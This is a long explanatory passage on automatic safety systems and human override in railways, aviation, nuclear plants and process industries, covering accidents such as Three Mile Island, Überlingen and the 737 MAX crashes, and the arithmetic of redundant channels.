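British drivers passed roughly 600 red signals a year in the late 1990s and roughly 300 a year a decade later. The new system can explain only part of this fall, because it often stops a train after it has passed the signal. Railways had also improved drivers' training and made some signals easier to see. The frequency of collisions is a better measure of the system's value. A crash near Talerddig, in Wales, in October 2024 was Britain's first fatal collision between trains in more than 25 years, according to The Independent's *Final report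 released on cause of fatal Wales train crash* (2026). That count excludes a 2001 accident at Great Heck, in which a car on the track derailed an express into the path of a freight train.

Automatic braking is of limited use if the wheels slide. At Talerddig, a train slid past its stopping point and crashed, and one passenger died. Investigators concluded that the driver could have prevented the crash by dropping sand on the rails to help the wheels grip.

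### How a braking curve works

Newer systems check the train's speed continuously instead of only at signals. An onboard computer calculates the highest speed from which the train could still stop in time. A train moving at speed *v*, with brakes that slow it at a constant rate *a*, needs a distance of *v*²/(2*a*) to stop. At 30 meters per second (67 miles per hour), with brakes that slow it by 0.5 meters per second every second, it needs 900 meters. At half that speed, it needs 225 meters.

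The computer can also work backward from the stopping point. With the same brakes, the train must go no faster than 20 meters per second at 400 meters from that point, and 10 meters per second at 100 meters. A line through all these limits is the braking curve. If the train only has to slow down for a bend, the curve ends at the bend's speed limit instead of at zero.

Downhill slopes and brake delays both lengthen the stopping distance. On a 1% downhill grade, gravity cancels about a fifth of the braking in this example, and the stopping distance from 30 meters per second grows to about 1,120 meters. If the brakes take 5 seconds to act, the train covers another 150 meters first, so on level track the computer has to intervene 1,050 meters before the stopping point. A 10-second warning for the driver would have to sound at 1,350 meters.

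The main American version is positive train control, or PTC. According to the Transportation Safety Board of Canada's *Positive train control system* (2026), it takes into account the train's speed and weight, the locomotive's control settings, the track's grade and curvature, and any speed restrictions. The system first warns the driver. If he does not respond, it applies the ordinary brakes, and it can apply the emergency brakes if necessary. He cannot release the brakes until the train has stopped completely. Such a system would probably have prevented the Waterfall accident, because it would have acted soon after the train exceeded the 75-kilometer-per-hour limit on the straight track before the curve.

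### Positive train control in use

In September 2008 a commuter train in Chatsworth, California, passed a red signal and hit a freight train. The crash killed 25 people, including the commuter train's driver, who had been sending text messages. Congress passed the Rail Safety Improvement Act the next month. The act required positive train control (PTC) on the largest freight railroads' busy main lines that carried certain hazardous materials, and on most lines with regular passenger trains.

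The railroads were supposed to finish installing positive train control (PTC) by the end of 2015, but Congress extended the deadline twice, as NASA's *C3RS PTC Study Report* notes. Eleven people died when Amtrak trains took curves much too fast and derailed in Philadelphia in 2015 and in DuPont, Washington, in 2017. PTC was not yet working at either place. In December 2020 the Federal Railroad Administration (2020) announced that PTC was operating on all 57,536 required route miles, which were owned or used by 41 railroads. The government had provided about $3.4 billion in grants and loans. Industry estimates put the total cost well above $10 billion.

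The results so far are encouraging but hard to measure. The last fatal accidents that positive train control would have prevented happened in 2018, according to a federal count reported by the magazine Trains. That count seems to date from about the time the railroads finished the system, so it cannot show how well the system has worked since. Federal investigators had counted more than 300 deaths in such accidents since 1969, or about six a year. Many of the victims died in a few large crashes, so a few years without deaths are weak evidence that the system works.

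General accident figures are even less useful for judging PTC. The Association of American Railroads' *FRA Data Confirm Freight Rail Achieved Record Safety Performance in 2025* reports that accidents caused by human factors fell 19.7% in 2025. But PTC had already been in full operation for five years, and many accidents happen in rail yards, where railroads generally do not use it.

PTC also stops trains when it should not. The Federal Railroad Administration acknowledges in a 2026 research report that unnecessary stops and slowdowns can significantly disrupt railroads. When the system does not work at all, a railroad has to either stop its trains or run them without protection. In *Positive Train Control Systems* (2024), the agency proposed new rules because the existing ones did not adequately cover such outages. On December 5, 2025, a server failure disabled PTC on two connected Florida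 railroads, including Brightline's passenger line. PolicyRisk's *Feds Let Florida Trains Run with Broken Crash-Prevention Computers* reports that the agency let them operate without it for three days, with lower speed limits and other restrictions.

### The Washington Metro collision

Automatic train protection depends on knowing where the other trains are. Washington's Metrorail locates them with track circuits. A transmitter sends an electrical signal through a section of rail to a receiver. When a train enters the section, its wheels and axles connect the two rails and keep the signal from reaching the receiver, so the system treats the section as occupied. A broken wire also cuts off the signal, as it would in an emergency stop circuit, so most faults stop trains unnecessarily instead of letting them collide.

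On June 22, 2009, a track circuit near Fort Totten station failed to detect a standing train. The National Transportation Safety Board's *Collision of Two Washington Metropolitan Area Transit Authority Metrorail Trains* (2010) traces the resulting crash to faulty electronics that produced a stray signal. The receiver could not distinguish it from the real one, so the system treated the section as empty. The next train, which was running automatically, had stopped, but after 39 seconds it received a command to travel at 55 miles per hour. It hit the standing train less than a minute later. Its operator pressed the emergency brake before the collision, but she and eight other people on her train died.

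Metro, the transit authority, had two near-collisions in 2005, when a track circuit near another station also failed to detect stopped trains. It developed a better test for track circuits, but none of the technicians investigators interviewed after the 2009 crash knew about it. The NTSB concluded that the test would have revealed the fault at Fort Totten.

After the crash, Metro had its operators drive all trains by hand. Randy Clarke, its chief executive, argues in KSL's *Some US transit systems weigh whether to run trains without a human* that the accident had nothing to do with automatic driving. He is right that the fault was in train detection. A train under manual control would have received the same false speed command, although its driver might have braked sooner on seeing the train ahead.

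Automatic driving returned to the Red Line in December 2024, with an operator still in the cab. By then Metro had replaced older track circuits, aligned its maintenance with manufacturers' recommendations and added tools to find circuits that fail to detect trains, according to Mass Transit's *WMATA to begin first phase of automatic train operation on Red Line*.

The automatic trains overran Red Line stations about 220 times by April 2025, compared with 144 overruns on the entire system in 2023, according to The GW Hatchet's *Metro expands weekend hours automatic train operation* (2025). The Washington Metrorail Safety Commission, an independent regulator, refused that month to let Metro extend automatic driving to other lines. Metro replied that only three stops in 10,000 had ended in an overrun. It also claimed that automatic trains had not passed a single red signal, while human operators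 had passed three, according to Trains' *DC Metrorail blocked from expanded use of ATO system*. Both sides had a point, since a train that misses its platform is unreliable, but passing a red signal is much more likely to cause a collision.

The commission approved automatic driving on two more lines in May 2025, although Trains' *DC Metrorail still seeking cause of automated operation overruns* (2025) reports that the commission still wanted tests to find the cause of the overruns. The whole system was using automatic driving by mid-June.

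Trains on Washington's Metrorail still pass red signals. The Washington Metrorail Safety Commission's *Rail Vehicle Operators Entering Stop-and-Proceed Mode Inspection* (2026) reports 12 cases in 2025 and 11 in the first half of 2026. The commission calls this an increase of about 83% in the rate, but with such small numbers, chance alone would produce a difference this large about one time in ten.

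One of the 2026 cases involved a weakness in the protection system. When a train stops receiving speed commands, its operator can switch to a mode that lets it move at up to 15 miles per hour, so that a faulty track circuit doesn't strand a train full of passengers. The operator is supposed to get a controller's permission first. The commission preliminarily found that an operator's failure to do so had contributed to an overrun in March. Its inspector then checked seven other uses of the mode and found one without permission.

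### Trains without drivers

Lille, in France, opened a driverless metro in 1983, and Vancouver followed within three years. In 2012, Paris finished converting its oldest line, which had opened in 1900, to driverless trains. It moved the line's drivers to other jobs.

A driverless train needs something to replace the person who watches the track. Many systems use platform doors, which stay closed until a train has stopped behind them. Streetsblog USA's *The Simple Design Change That Could Open the Doors to Automated Rail* (2026) explains that the doors keep people and dropped objects off the track, so the control system has fewer unexpected obstacles to handle. The doors are also useful on lines where trains have drivers. Singapore had them when its first line opened in 1987, long before it had driverless trains.

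Passengers in these cities seem to have accepted driverless trains, but the main evidence is that they ride them, and some may have no convenient alternative. They also had less to get used to than elevator passengers did, because an elevator operator stood beside the passengers and opened the doors, while a subway driver sits out of sight in a cab. In cities that built new driverless lines, those lines had never had drivers to remove.

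Honolulu's driverless line, which opened in 2023, has had no crashes or injuries associated with automation, according to its project director in the KSL report. He thinks full automation is safer than a mixed system because a person might clear a train to leave with a door open. He has an interest in saying so, and three years on one line is a short record.

Resistance is stronger where automation would replace existing drivers. In April 2026 Metro's board approved a $913 million plan for the Red Line that includes platform doors and new signaling, and trains could run without anyone in the cab by 2032 or 2033. A spokesman for the operators' union said the union feared job losses. He also questioned whether trains would be safe without an operator, and thought Metro should first deal with about $15 billion of needed repairs (Ryan, 2026, *Metro board to vote on plan to fully automate Red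 Line*). The last objection has some force, because better maintenance would have prevented the Fort Totten crash.

John Samuelsen, president of another transit union, raises a different problem in the KSL report: if a driverless train breaks down in a tunnel, passengers may have to get out by themselves beside an electrified rail. Braking systems and platform doors do not help with this. Clarke says Metro will still need workers to respond to emergencies, but they may take time to reach a train, whereas an operator would already be on board. Streetsblog USA reports that Metro's longer-term plan would keep an attendant on the train. This would address much of Samuelsen's objection but reduce the savings on wages.

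Some passengers are uneasy too. In the week of the board's vote, a maintenance vehicle hit the back of a Metro train and injured 11 people. Officials did not connect the collision with automation, but several riders said it had immediately reminded them of Fort Totten (FOX 5 DC, *WMATA board approves plan aimed at automating trains*).

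## Manual override and the question of who has the last word

Railways can let positive train control overrule a driver because a stopped train is usually safe. The choice between person and machine is harder for an airliner, which cannot stop in the air, and for a reactor, whose fuel keeps giving off heat after shutdown. Designers must decide in advance which prevails when the two disagree. An override gives the person the last word, while a limit that the person cannot exceed gives it to the engineers who programmed the machine.

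### Hard and soft limits on airliners

An aircraft's flight envelope is the range of speeds, angles and loads within which it stays controllable and structurally sound. On a fly-by-wire aircraft, the pilot's controls send electrical signals to computers, which move the control surfaces. Engineers can therefore program limits on what the pilot can make the aircraft do, as Airbus did on the A320 in 1988. According to Airbus' *Safety innovation 7 flight envelope protection* (2023), the computers limit speed, pitch, bank, structural load and the angle of attack, which is the angle at which the wing meets the air. If that angle gets too large, the wing stalls and loses much of its lift.

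In normal operation these limits are "hard", meaning no amount of force on the stick will take the aircraft past them. They remain in place after any single system failure, but certain combinations of failures can remove some or all of them.

Boeing's first fly-by-wire airliner, the 777, has "soft" limits. Warnings sound and the controls get heavier as the pilot approaches a limit, but the pilot can exceed it by pulling hard enough (Evans, *Safety in Avionics*, 1999). A protected switch also gives the pilot direct control of the aircraft. An Airbus has no single switch for this, although the crew can get past the limits by turning off some of the computers.

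The difference matters most when a pilot has to pull up sharply. The design limit that Evans describes is 2.5 g, or two and a half times normal gravity, and a 50% safety margin means the structure should hold together up to about 3.75 g. Airbus's computers prevent the pilot from exceeding 2.5 g. Ron Rogers, an A320 pilot who worked on aircraft development for the Air Line Pilots Association, thought a pilot about to hit a mountain should be able to use the margin. Too much g may damage the aircraft, he wrote, but its "structural integrity is more severely compromised by terrain impact".

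Pilots who agreed with Rogers pointed to a China Airlines Boeing 747 that lost power in one engine over the Pacific in 1985. The autopilot corrected for the uneven thrust until it reached the limit of its control, and then the aircraft rolled over and fell about six miles in two minutes. The crew pulled about 5 g during the dive, tearing off parts of the tail, and landed in San Francisco. John Lauber, who ran Airbus's safety office in Washington, replied that an Airbus would not have fallen into the dive because its low-speed protection would have given up some altitude to maintain speed.

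Lauber also argued that hard limits help a pilot escape from terrain. The pilot can pull the stick all the way back at once, without worrying about stalling the aircraft or breaking it, while the computers retract the speed brakes and apply takeoff thrust. In most cases he loses less height this way than by feeling for the limit. Rogers wanted a button on the stick that would allow an extra half g with each press. Lauber objected that the extra half g could turn an approaching stall into a real one, and that nobody had the data to train pilots in using such a button.

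Rogers was thinking of an emergency that the designers had not foreseen, while Lauber was thinking of an ordinary pilot who pulls too hard in fright. Lauber's case is probably more common, which favors hard limits as long as the computers have accurate data. But on Qantas Flight 72, in October 2008, one of the three units that supply an Airbus A330 with air data sent false angle-of-attack readings, and the flight computers twice pushed the nose down during level cruise. The captain pulled back on his stick, but at first the aircraft did not respond. The sudden drops injured more than 100 people.

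### What accident records can show

Airbus reports 89% fewer loss-of-control accidents for the latest generations of airliners, which have envelope protection. These aircraft are clearly safer, and the protection is a plausible reason, but they also have better displays and warnings than older aircraft, and their pilots have trained on better simulators. The figure is even weaker evidence on whether hard limits are better than soft ones, because Airbus does not break it down by type of limit and counts Boeing's 777 and 787 among the aircraft with envelope protection.

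Comparing the two manufacturers directly would not settle the question either, because these accidents are so rare. Suppose one design averages one loss-of-control accident in 20 million flights and the other averages two. After 20 million flights with each, there would still be about a 39% chance that the worse design had had no more accidents than the better one. Single crashes are hard to interpret too. Air France Flight 447, an Airbus, stalled over the Atlantic in 2009, but ice on its speed sensors had already disabled its stall protection.

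The industry has not chosen between hard and soft limits. SKYbrary's *SE040* records a safety measure that calls for manufacturers to protect new designs against low speed, steep banks and uneven thrust, using either type.

### The odds when person and machine disagree

A simple example with made-up numbers shows why neither the person nor the machine should always prevail. Suppose both answer the same yes-or-no question, such as whether an aircraft is about to stall. The machine errs with probability *a* and the person with probability *h*, and their errors are independent. They disagree when exactly one of them is wrong. The probability that only the machine is wrong is *a*(1 − *h*), and the probability that only the person is wrong is *h*(1 − *a*). When they disagree, the probability that the machine is wrong is therefore

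*a*(1 − *h*) / [*a*(1 − *h*) + *h*(1 − *a*)]

If the machine errs once in 1,000 cases and the person once in 100, the machine is wrong in about 9% of their disagreements, so a person who overrode it every time would be wrong ten times out of eleven. But if a sensor fault raises the machine's error rate to 0.5, the machine is wrong in 99% of disagreements, and the person should nearly always override it. In general, when the two disagree, the machine is more likely to be wrong whenever its error rate, *a*, is greater than the person's, *h*.

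An override therefore helps only if people can tell a working machine from a faulty one. Suppose the sensor is faulty in one case out of 1,000. In a million cases, a machine that always had the last word would make about 1,500 errors, while a person who always had it would make 10,000. A person who overrode the machine only when the sensor had really failed would reduce the total to about 1,000. But even a person who recognized every real fault would cause more errors than they prevented if they also wrongly suspected a fault in more than about 5% of normal cases.

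In practice, the person's errors and the machine's are often not independent. A false reading can mislead both, and confusion makes the person more likely to err just when the alarms are sounding. One of the two possible mistakes may also be far worse than the other. In a reactor that is losing coolant, for example, too little emergency water is a much bigger problem than too much.

### Three Mile Island

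Shortly after 4 a.m. on March 28, 1979, the pumps that fed water to the steam generators stopped at Unit 2 of the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. Without that water to carry heat away, the reactor's own coolant heated up and its pressure rose. A relief valve opened, and eight seconds after the pumps stopped, the reactor shut down automatically. The valve should have closed a few seconds later, but it stuck open. A light in the control room showed that the power used to open the valve was off, and the operators took this to mean that the valve had closed.

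Coolant escaped through the valve and the pressure fell. Two minutes into the accident, two emergency pumps automatically began injecting about 1,000 gallons of water a minute. But the operators were watching the water level in the pressurizer, a tank connected to the cooling system, and it was rising. They had been trained to keep the system from filling completely with water, because the pressure would then be hard to control. About two and a half minutes after the pumps started, an operator shut one down and cut the flow from the other to less than 100 gallons a minute.

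The tank was filling even though the system was losing water. Steam bubbles soon formed in the reactor and pushed more water into the tank, which made the reading even more misleading. At 6:22 a.m. the operators closed a backup valve and stopped the leak. By then the top of the core was above the water. About half the core eventually melted, although little radiation escaped from the plant.

The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island found that the core would not have been damaged if the operators had left the emergency pumps at full flow, even with the relief valve stuck open. It did not blame only the operators for their mistake. In an earlier accident at another plant, operators had also mistakenly turned off emergency cooling. Thirteen months before Three Mile Island, a senior engineer at the company that supplied the reactor wrote a memorandum urging the company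 to send out clear instructions, but no new instructions followed.

The control room made a correct diagnosis harder. According to the commission, more than 100 alarms went off in the first few minutes, and the operators had no way to suppress the unimportant ones. Instruments showed the coolant's pressure and temperature, but none showed directly that the combination meant the water was turning to steam. The operators also dismissed an important clue. The drainpipe beyond the relief valve reached 285 degrees Fahrenheit, and one procedure gave 200 degrees as a sign of an open valve, but they ignored the reading because a slight leak had kept the pipe hot for some time.

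The operators were wrong to override the emergency pumps, but someone had to intervene to stop the leak through the relief valve, which would not close by itself. A ban on all intervention would have kept the emergency cooling on but let the leak continue.

### How reactor rules limit intervention

American regulations already incorporated a 1971 engineering standard under which a protective action, once started, must run to completion. Only a deliberate act by the operators can then return the system to normal. The rule works well for an emergency shutdown, because the control rods drop into the core within seconds and nobody should be able to stop them halfway. But emergency cooling may have to run for hours, with no obvious end, and somebody eventually has to reduce it. A later version of the standard keeps the rule but expressly allows deliberate intervention. The operators at Three Mile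 Island acted deliberately, so the rule could not have stopped them.

In April 1979, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission told plants with reactors of the same make that operators could cut back emergency injection only if the low-pressure pumps had already taken over, or if injection had run for at least 20 minutes and the coolant was at least 50 degrees Fahrenheit below its boiling point. The commission later required instruments that showed how close the coolant was to boiling and whether the relief valve was actually open. Operators could still override the system, but they had a better basis for deciding when to do so.

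Another approach is to give operators time to think. In Germany, reactor designers generally assume that nobody will act in the first 30 minutes of an accident, so the automatic systems have to handle it alone. Westinghouse designed its AP1000 reactor to keep the core cool for 72 hours without operators or outside power, using gravity and natural circulation instead of pumps. An operator who does not have to act quickly is less likely to act on a wrong diagnosis. But even though these plants are designed to run without help for these periods, an operator may still be able to interfere sooner.

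Under the International Atomic Energy Agency's design requirements, a nuclear plant's design must prevent operators from making the protection system less effective, but must not counteract their correct actions during an accident. This aim is sensible, but to meet it designers would need to know in advance which actions will be correct.

In *Reader Feedback*, a letter to a process-control magazine, Martel (2014) objects to systems that override the operator. He was answering an article that used Three Mile Island to argue for such systems. He writes that digital controllers can fail unpredictably and that many industrial processes have no safe state in which to fail. He considers accurate sensors, training and management oversight better remedies. His objection is stronger for equipment that must keep working, such as a coolant pump, than for an emergency shutdown, which puts the reactor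 in a much safer state.

### The collision over Überlingen

Airliners carry a collision-avoidance system called TCAS, which exchanges radio signals with nearby aircraft and estimates how soon they will meet. If two aircraft get too close, their systems coordinate so that one crew hears an instruction to climb and the other to descend. The crews normally carry out the instructions themselves.

Late on July 1, 2002, a Russian Tupolev airliner and a Boeing 757 cargo plane were approaching each other at 36,000 feet near Überlingen, in southern Germany. The controller in Zurich was working alone at two screens during maintenance that had disabled the main telephone system and part of the equipment that warned of conflicts. He noticed the danger late and told the Russian crew to descend. Seven seconds later, TCAS instructed them to climb and the crew of the 757 to descend.

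The 757 crew followed its TCAS instruction. The Tupolev's copilot pointed out the TCAS instruction to climb, but the controller repeated his order to descend and the crew kept descending. The aircraft collided about 36 seconds after the first TCAS instructions. All 71 people on the two planes died, most of them children.

The controller's order would have worked if the other aircraft had stayed level, and so would the TCAS instructions if both crews had followed them. The situation became so dangerous because one crew obeyed the controller and the other obeyed TCAS. The formula for a single yes-or-no choice leaves out this need for coordination. TCAS could coordinate both aircraft, whereas the controller did not know that the 757 was descending too. Its crew reported the descent by radio in the last seconds, but he did not take in the message.

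German investigators found that the international rules and the operating instructions on TCAS were incomplete and partly contradictory. Some of the guidance for the Russian crew gave the controller's instructions priority over TCAS. The danger was already apparent in January 2001, when two Japanese airliners nearly collided after one crew followed a controller's mistaken order that contradicted TCAS.

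In 2003 the International Civil Aviation Organization clarified that pilots must follow a TCAS instruction even if it contradicts the controller. They may refuse only if following it would endanger the aircraft. Once a crew reports such an instruction, the controller must not try to change the aircraft's path until the conflict is over.

### The Boeing 737 MAX crashes

The larger engines Boeing put on the 737 to create the MAX changed how the aircraft handled at high angles of attack, so Boeing added software called MCAS to compensate. If a sensor showed a high angle of attack while the flaps were up and the autopilot was off, MCAS moved the horizontal stabilizer, the small wing at the tail, to push the nose down. The aircraft had two of these sensors, but MCAS used only one at a time.

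The pilots had two main ways to override MCAS. Switches on the control wheel moved the stabilizer back electrically, but MCAS could start again five seconds after the pilot released them. Two cutout switches disconnected the stabilizer's motor, and the pilots then had to turn a wheel by hand to move the stabilizer. On earlier 737s, pulling back on the control column also stopped the motor from pushing the nose down. Boeing disabled this protection while MCAS was operating, because a pilot would naturally be pulling back in the situations MCAS was designed for.

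*Employee Grievance Redressal and Corporate Ethics* reports that Boeing left MCAS out of the pilots' manual. Boeing assumed that pilots would recognize an MCAS failure as a familiar stabilizer problem and respond within about four seconds.

On October 28, 2018, a faulty sensor triggered MCAS on a Lion Air flight to Jakarta. The crew, helped by a third pilot riding in the cockpit, used the cutout switches and completed the flight. The next day, another crew took off in the same aircraft with the same fault. The captain countered MCAS more than 20 times with the switches on the control wheel, then handed over to the first officer, whose corrections were too brief. The aircraft dived into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board.

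After that crash, Boeing and the Federal Aviation Administration reminded pilots about the cutout switches. On March 10, 2019, the crew of Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 did use them. A sensor had failed just after takeoff, and the captain's control column was shaking to warn of a stall that was not happening. MCAS pushed the nose down twice before the crew disconnected the motor, less than a minute after the first push. But the stabilizer was still tilted to push the nose down, and the engines were still at takeoff power. As the aircraft sped up, the force of air on the tail made the hand wheel too hard to turn. The crew apparently reconnected the motor to get electric control back, and MCAS pushed the nose down again. The aircraft hit the ground six minutes after takeoff, killing all 157 people on board.

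*AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) quotes the National Transportation Safety Board's conclusion that the pilots' responses differed on all three flights and did not match Boeing's assumptions. There is still dispute over how much blame the crews deserve. American investigators criticized Ethiopia's final report for saying too little about the crew's performance, including their failure to reduce thrust. Less speed would have made the wheel easier to turn. But only one of the three crews used the override successfully, and it had an extra pilot to help. Boeing should not have relied on an override so difficult to use, especially when one bad sensor could make it necessary.

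The 737 MAX crashes are poor evidence against the soft limits on the 777. The MAX does not have the 777's fly-by-wire system, and MCAS worked differently from a control that gets heavier near a limit. Kahn and colleagues suggest that Boeing may have broken its own principle of designing for pilots' past training and experience. They think either company's approach can work if the manufacturer applies it consistently and explains it to pilots.

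Before the MAX returned to service in the United States in late 2020, Boeing changed MCAS to compare the readings from both angle-of-attack sensors and stay off if they differed too much. MCAS can now act only once each time the angle of attack gets too high, and it cannot move the stabilizer further than pilots can counteract by pulling back on the control column. Pilots therefore no longer have to diagnose the fault within seconds to keep control.

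### Automatic ground-collision avoidance

An override does not help a fighter pilot who has blacked out in a hard turn or lost track of which way is up. Air Force Magazine attributed 75% of F-16 pilot deaths to flying a working aircraft into the ground. Engineers had fitted the F-16 with six warning systems, but the accident rate had not changed. Unconscious pilots could not respond to a warning, and others ignored the systems or switched them off because the warnings came too early.

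The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, or Auto-GCAS, takes over the controls instead. Niedober, Ho and colleagues (2014) explain how it works in *Influence of Cultural, Organizational and Automation Factors on Human-Automation Trust*. The computer locates the aircraft on a digital terrain map and repeatedly calculates the path the aircraft would follow in an emergency climb. If that path is about to touch the terrain, the system rolls the wings level and pulls up at 5 g. It returns control to the pilot as soon as the aircraft is clear.

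Research on Auto-GCAS began in the early 1980s, but the Air Force did not put it into regular service until 2014. *How Automation Distrust Leads to Pilot Deaths* (Brill, Rupert and Swanberg, 2021) reports "fierce resistance" from pilots. *Influence of Cultural, Organizational, and Automation Capability on Human Automation Trust* (Koltai, Ho and colleagues) reports that some people in the Air Force believed that the crashes the system was meant to prevent weeded out weak pilots. Money was another obstacle, because combat systems usually had priority over safety systems. The program gained support after 2003, when the secretary of defense ordered the armed services to halve their accidents. A later study concluded that fighter units could meet the target only with Auto-GCAS.

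The designers ranked three principles for the system: do no harm, stay out of the pilot's way, and avoid collisions. Avoiding collisions came last because pilots would have switched off a system that interfered with their missions.

To find out what pilots would consider interference, the engineers had them fly toward terrain and pull up at the limit of their comfort. The pilots then rated their anxiety, which showed whether they had pulled up sooner or later than they intended. The engineers concluded from these tests that an automatic recovery would be a nuisance if it began more than 1.5 seconds before the last moment it could still clear the ground. The program's manager told Air Force Magazine that the system acts with 0.25 to 0.8 seconds to spare, which is too late for the pilot to recover without help.

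This timing largely solves the problem of knowing when the pilot is wrong. A pilot who has still not pulled up in the last second is very probably unconscious, disoriented or unaware of the ground. Earlier in the dive he may have a good reason for flying low, and the system does not intervene.

Pilots can switch the system off, and DefenceTalk reports that they can end an automatic recovery at any time. Disoriented pilots can also start a recovery themselves. During the first rescue, the pilot added to the automatic climb by pulling 7 g.

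Lyons, Ho and colleagues (2015), in *Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System*, interviewed 15 test pilots about why they trusted Auto-GCAS. The lack of false alarms mattered most. The pilots also trusted it because they had seen it work repeatedly and because it flew the maneuver they had learned to fly themselves. Two arrowheads on the cockpit display move toward each other as a recovery approaches, so the takeover does not surprise the pilot. The pilots interviewed had helped test the system, so they were not typical of its eventual users. Some of them told Koltai and colleagues that older pilots might be the slowest to accept it, but this was only an impression.

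*Examination of Factors Related to Pilot Acceptance Behaviors* (2019) surveyed 142 operational F-16 pilots and found that those who considered the system useful tended to use it more. Pilots may use the system more because they consider it useful, but they may also come to see it as useful because they have used it.

The system saved two pilots within four months of entering service. One of them wrote to thank its developers and mentioned that he had known two pilots who died in recent F-16 crashes. The Air Force Research Laboratory's page *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* now credits it with saving 12 pilots and 11 aircraft since September 2014. This count is more convincing than most claims of prevented accidents, because the system acts only when the aircraft is about to hit the ground. But it leaves out any crashes the system failed to prevent. The system's success also helped it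 spread. The F-35 received it in 2019, seven years earlier than planned, according to Janes.

Pilots may now trust Auto-GCAS too much. Lyons and colleagues warn that a pilot who expects the system to save him might fly more aggressively, or use the arrowheads to judge how close to the ground he can go.

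## Redundant controls and the failures they share

The repaired 737 MAX software compares two sensors, so it can detect that one is wrong but not which one. A third sensor can show which is wrong, as long as the other two have not failed in the same way. Spare components can make a safety system more than a hundred times as dependable if they fail independently. But a single flood, programming error or careless repair can disable them all at once, which engineers call a common-cause failure.

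### Failing to act and acting falsely

Suppose a switch shuts down a chemical plant when the pressure gets too high. If its contacts weld together, the switch fails to act and the pressure keeps rising. If a wire comes loose, the switch stops the plant when nothing is wrong with it. *Spurious activation analysis of safety-instrumented systems* points out that fail-safe design makes false stops more likely, because a system that shuts the plant down whenever it loses power will also do so when only the power supply is faulty.

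False stops cost money and can be dangerous. Ye notes in a paper on industrial safety systems that people may make mistakes when they reset and restart a plant. The main international standards for these systems still contain no formulas for estimating how often false stops will happen.

When a plant has more than one shutdown switch, designers can choose how many must signal before the plant stops. In a one-out-of-two arrangement, either switch can stop it. The system fails to act only if both switches are stuck, but a false signal from either one causes a shutdown. A two-out-of-two arrangement requires a signal from both switches, which nearly eliminates false stops but allows one stuck switch to prevent a necessary stop. In a two-out-of-three arrangement, the plant stops when any two switches signal, so a single stuck switch can't prevent a necessary stop and a single false signal can't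 cause a shutdown.

A worked example in PTQ (2024), a refining industry magazine, shows the size of these effects. Its figures correspond to switches that are tested every year and that each develop a hidden dangerous fault once in 50 years and give a false signal once in 100 years.

| Arrangement | Chance of failing to act when needed | False stops per year |
|---|---|---|
| One switch | 0.01 | 0.01 |
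| One out of two | 0.00013 | 0.02 |
| Two out of two | 0.02 | 0.0001 |
| Two out of three | 0.0004 | 0.0003 |

Two-out-of-three voting is much less likely than a single switch to fail to act or to stop falsely, but it is not the best arrangement for preventing either failure. Three switches form three different pairs, and the failure of any pair defeats the system. Instrumentation Tools' *2oo3 Voting Architecture* explains that a two-out-of-three system is therefore three times as likely to fail to act as a one-out-of-two system, and stops falsely three times as often as a two-out-of-two system. It is popular despite its cost because most plants cannot ignore either kind of failure.

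Redundant controllers can outvote a faulty one only while they stay synchronized and can communicate reliably. Reliabilityweb's *Why a single safety controller failure triggered a gas turbine trip* describes a turbine that shut down when one of its three controllers failed, although the other two should have kept it running.

### What a second channel is worth

Engineers call a complete path from sensor to shutoff a channel. Suppose a channel develops hidden dangerous faults at an average rate of *r* per hour, and technicians test it every *T* hours and repair any fault they find. The probability that the channel has failed *t* hours after a test is about *rt*, as long as *rt* is small. This probability rises steadily from zero just after one test to *rT* just before the next, so on average the channel is unavailable for a fraction *rT*/2 of the time.

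If two channels fail independently at rate *r* and technicians test them together, the probability that both have failed at time *t* is (*rt*)². The average of *t*² over the test interval *T* is *T*²/3, so the pair is unavailable for a fraction (*rT*)²/3 of the time. Multiplying the two channels' averages would give (*rT*)²/4, which is too low because both channels are most likely to have failed at the same moment, just before the test. Lundteigen and Rausand, in *PFD formulas in IEC 61508*, work from downtime. When both channels fail between tests, the pair is unavailable for the last third of the interval on average.

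If *r* is one fault per million hours and *T* is a year, or 8,760 hours, one channel is unavailable for about 0.44% of the time, or 38 hours a year. The pair is unavailable for about 0.0026% of the time, or 13 minutes a year, which is about 170 times less.

This calculation assumes that nothing disables both channels at once. Engineers usually allow for shared causes with a single number, *b*, the fraction of a channel's failures that disable the other channel too. The pair's unavailability is then about

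[(1 − *b*)*rT*]²/3 + *b* × *rT*/2

The first term covers separate failures. The second treats the pair as one channel that fails at the lower rate of *br*. If *b* is 5%, the first term is 0.000023 and the second is 0.00022. The total is about 0.00024, or two hours a year. Shared causes account for nine tenths of that total. The second channel makes the system only 18 times better, although 95% of failures are independent.

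The formula also implies a limit to what duplication can achieve. *Simplified formulae for complex architectures* (Groot, 2025) in effect gives the pair's unavailability as four thirds of the square of a single channel's, plus *b* times a single channel's. Even if separate failures were so rare that the squared term was negligible, the second term would remain, so with *b* at 5%, a pair can never be more than 20 times better than one channel.

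The benefit of a third channel depends on how many channels must agree before the system acts. The Norwegian oil industry uses a method that allows for shared causes that hit only some of the channels. According to the table in Lundteigen and Rausand's *Calculation of PFD using PDS method*, adding a third channel to a pair halves the shared term if any one of the three can act, but doubles it if two must agree. With the figures above, a two-out-of-three system would be unavailable for about 0.0005 of the time, twice as much as the pair, though the third channel prevents false stops.

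Changing the test schedule may help more than adding equipment. Course notes from NTNU, a Norwegian technical university, describe staggered tests, in which technicians check one channel halfway between tests of the other. If they also check the second channel as soon as they find a fault in the first, a shared failure stays hidden for three months on average instead of six. In the example, this cuts the pair's unavailability by about half, to 0.00012.

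### How common shared failures are

For years the oil industry based its values of *b* mainly on expert judgment and figures from nuclear plants. In *Common Cause Failures in Safety Instrumented Systems*, Hauge, Hoem and colleagues (2015) reviewed about 12,000 maintenance notifications from six oil and gas installations to see which failures shared a cause. They recommended values of 11% to 20% for various valves, detectors and sensors, compared with 5% to 7% in the industry's 2013 handbook. With *b* at 12%, the pair in the example is unavailable for 0.00055 of the time, more than twice the earlier figure.

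Hauge and his coauthors sorted the causes into design, environment, and operation and maintenance. Channels of the same make can share a manufacturing defect, corrode in the same salty air, or be affected by the same technician's mistake. For certain kinds of equipment, some installations had no shared failures while others had many, so an average value of *b* may be badly wrong for a particular plant. PDS Forum's *PDS Data Handbook* (2021) has since updated the values using more operating experience.

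### Twenty-seven versions of one program

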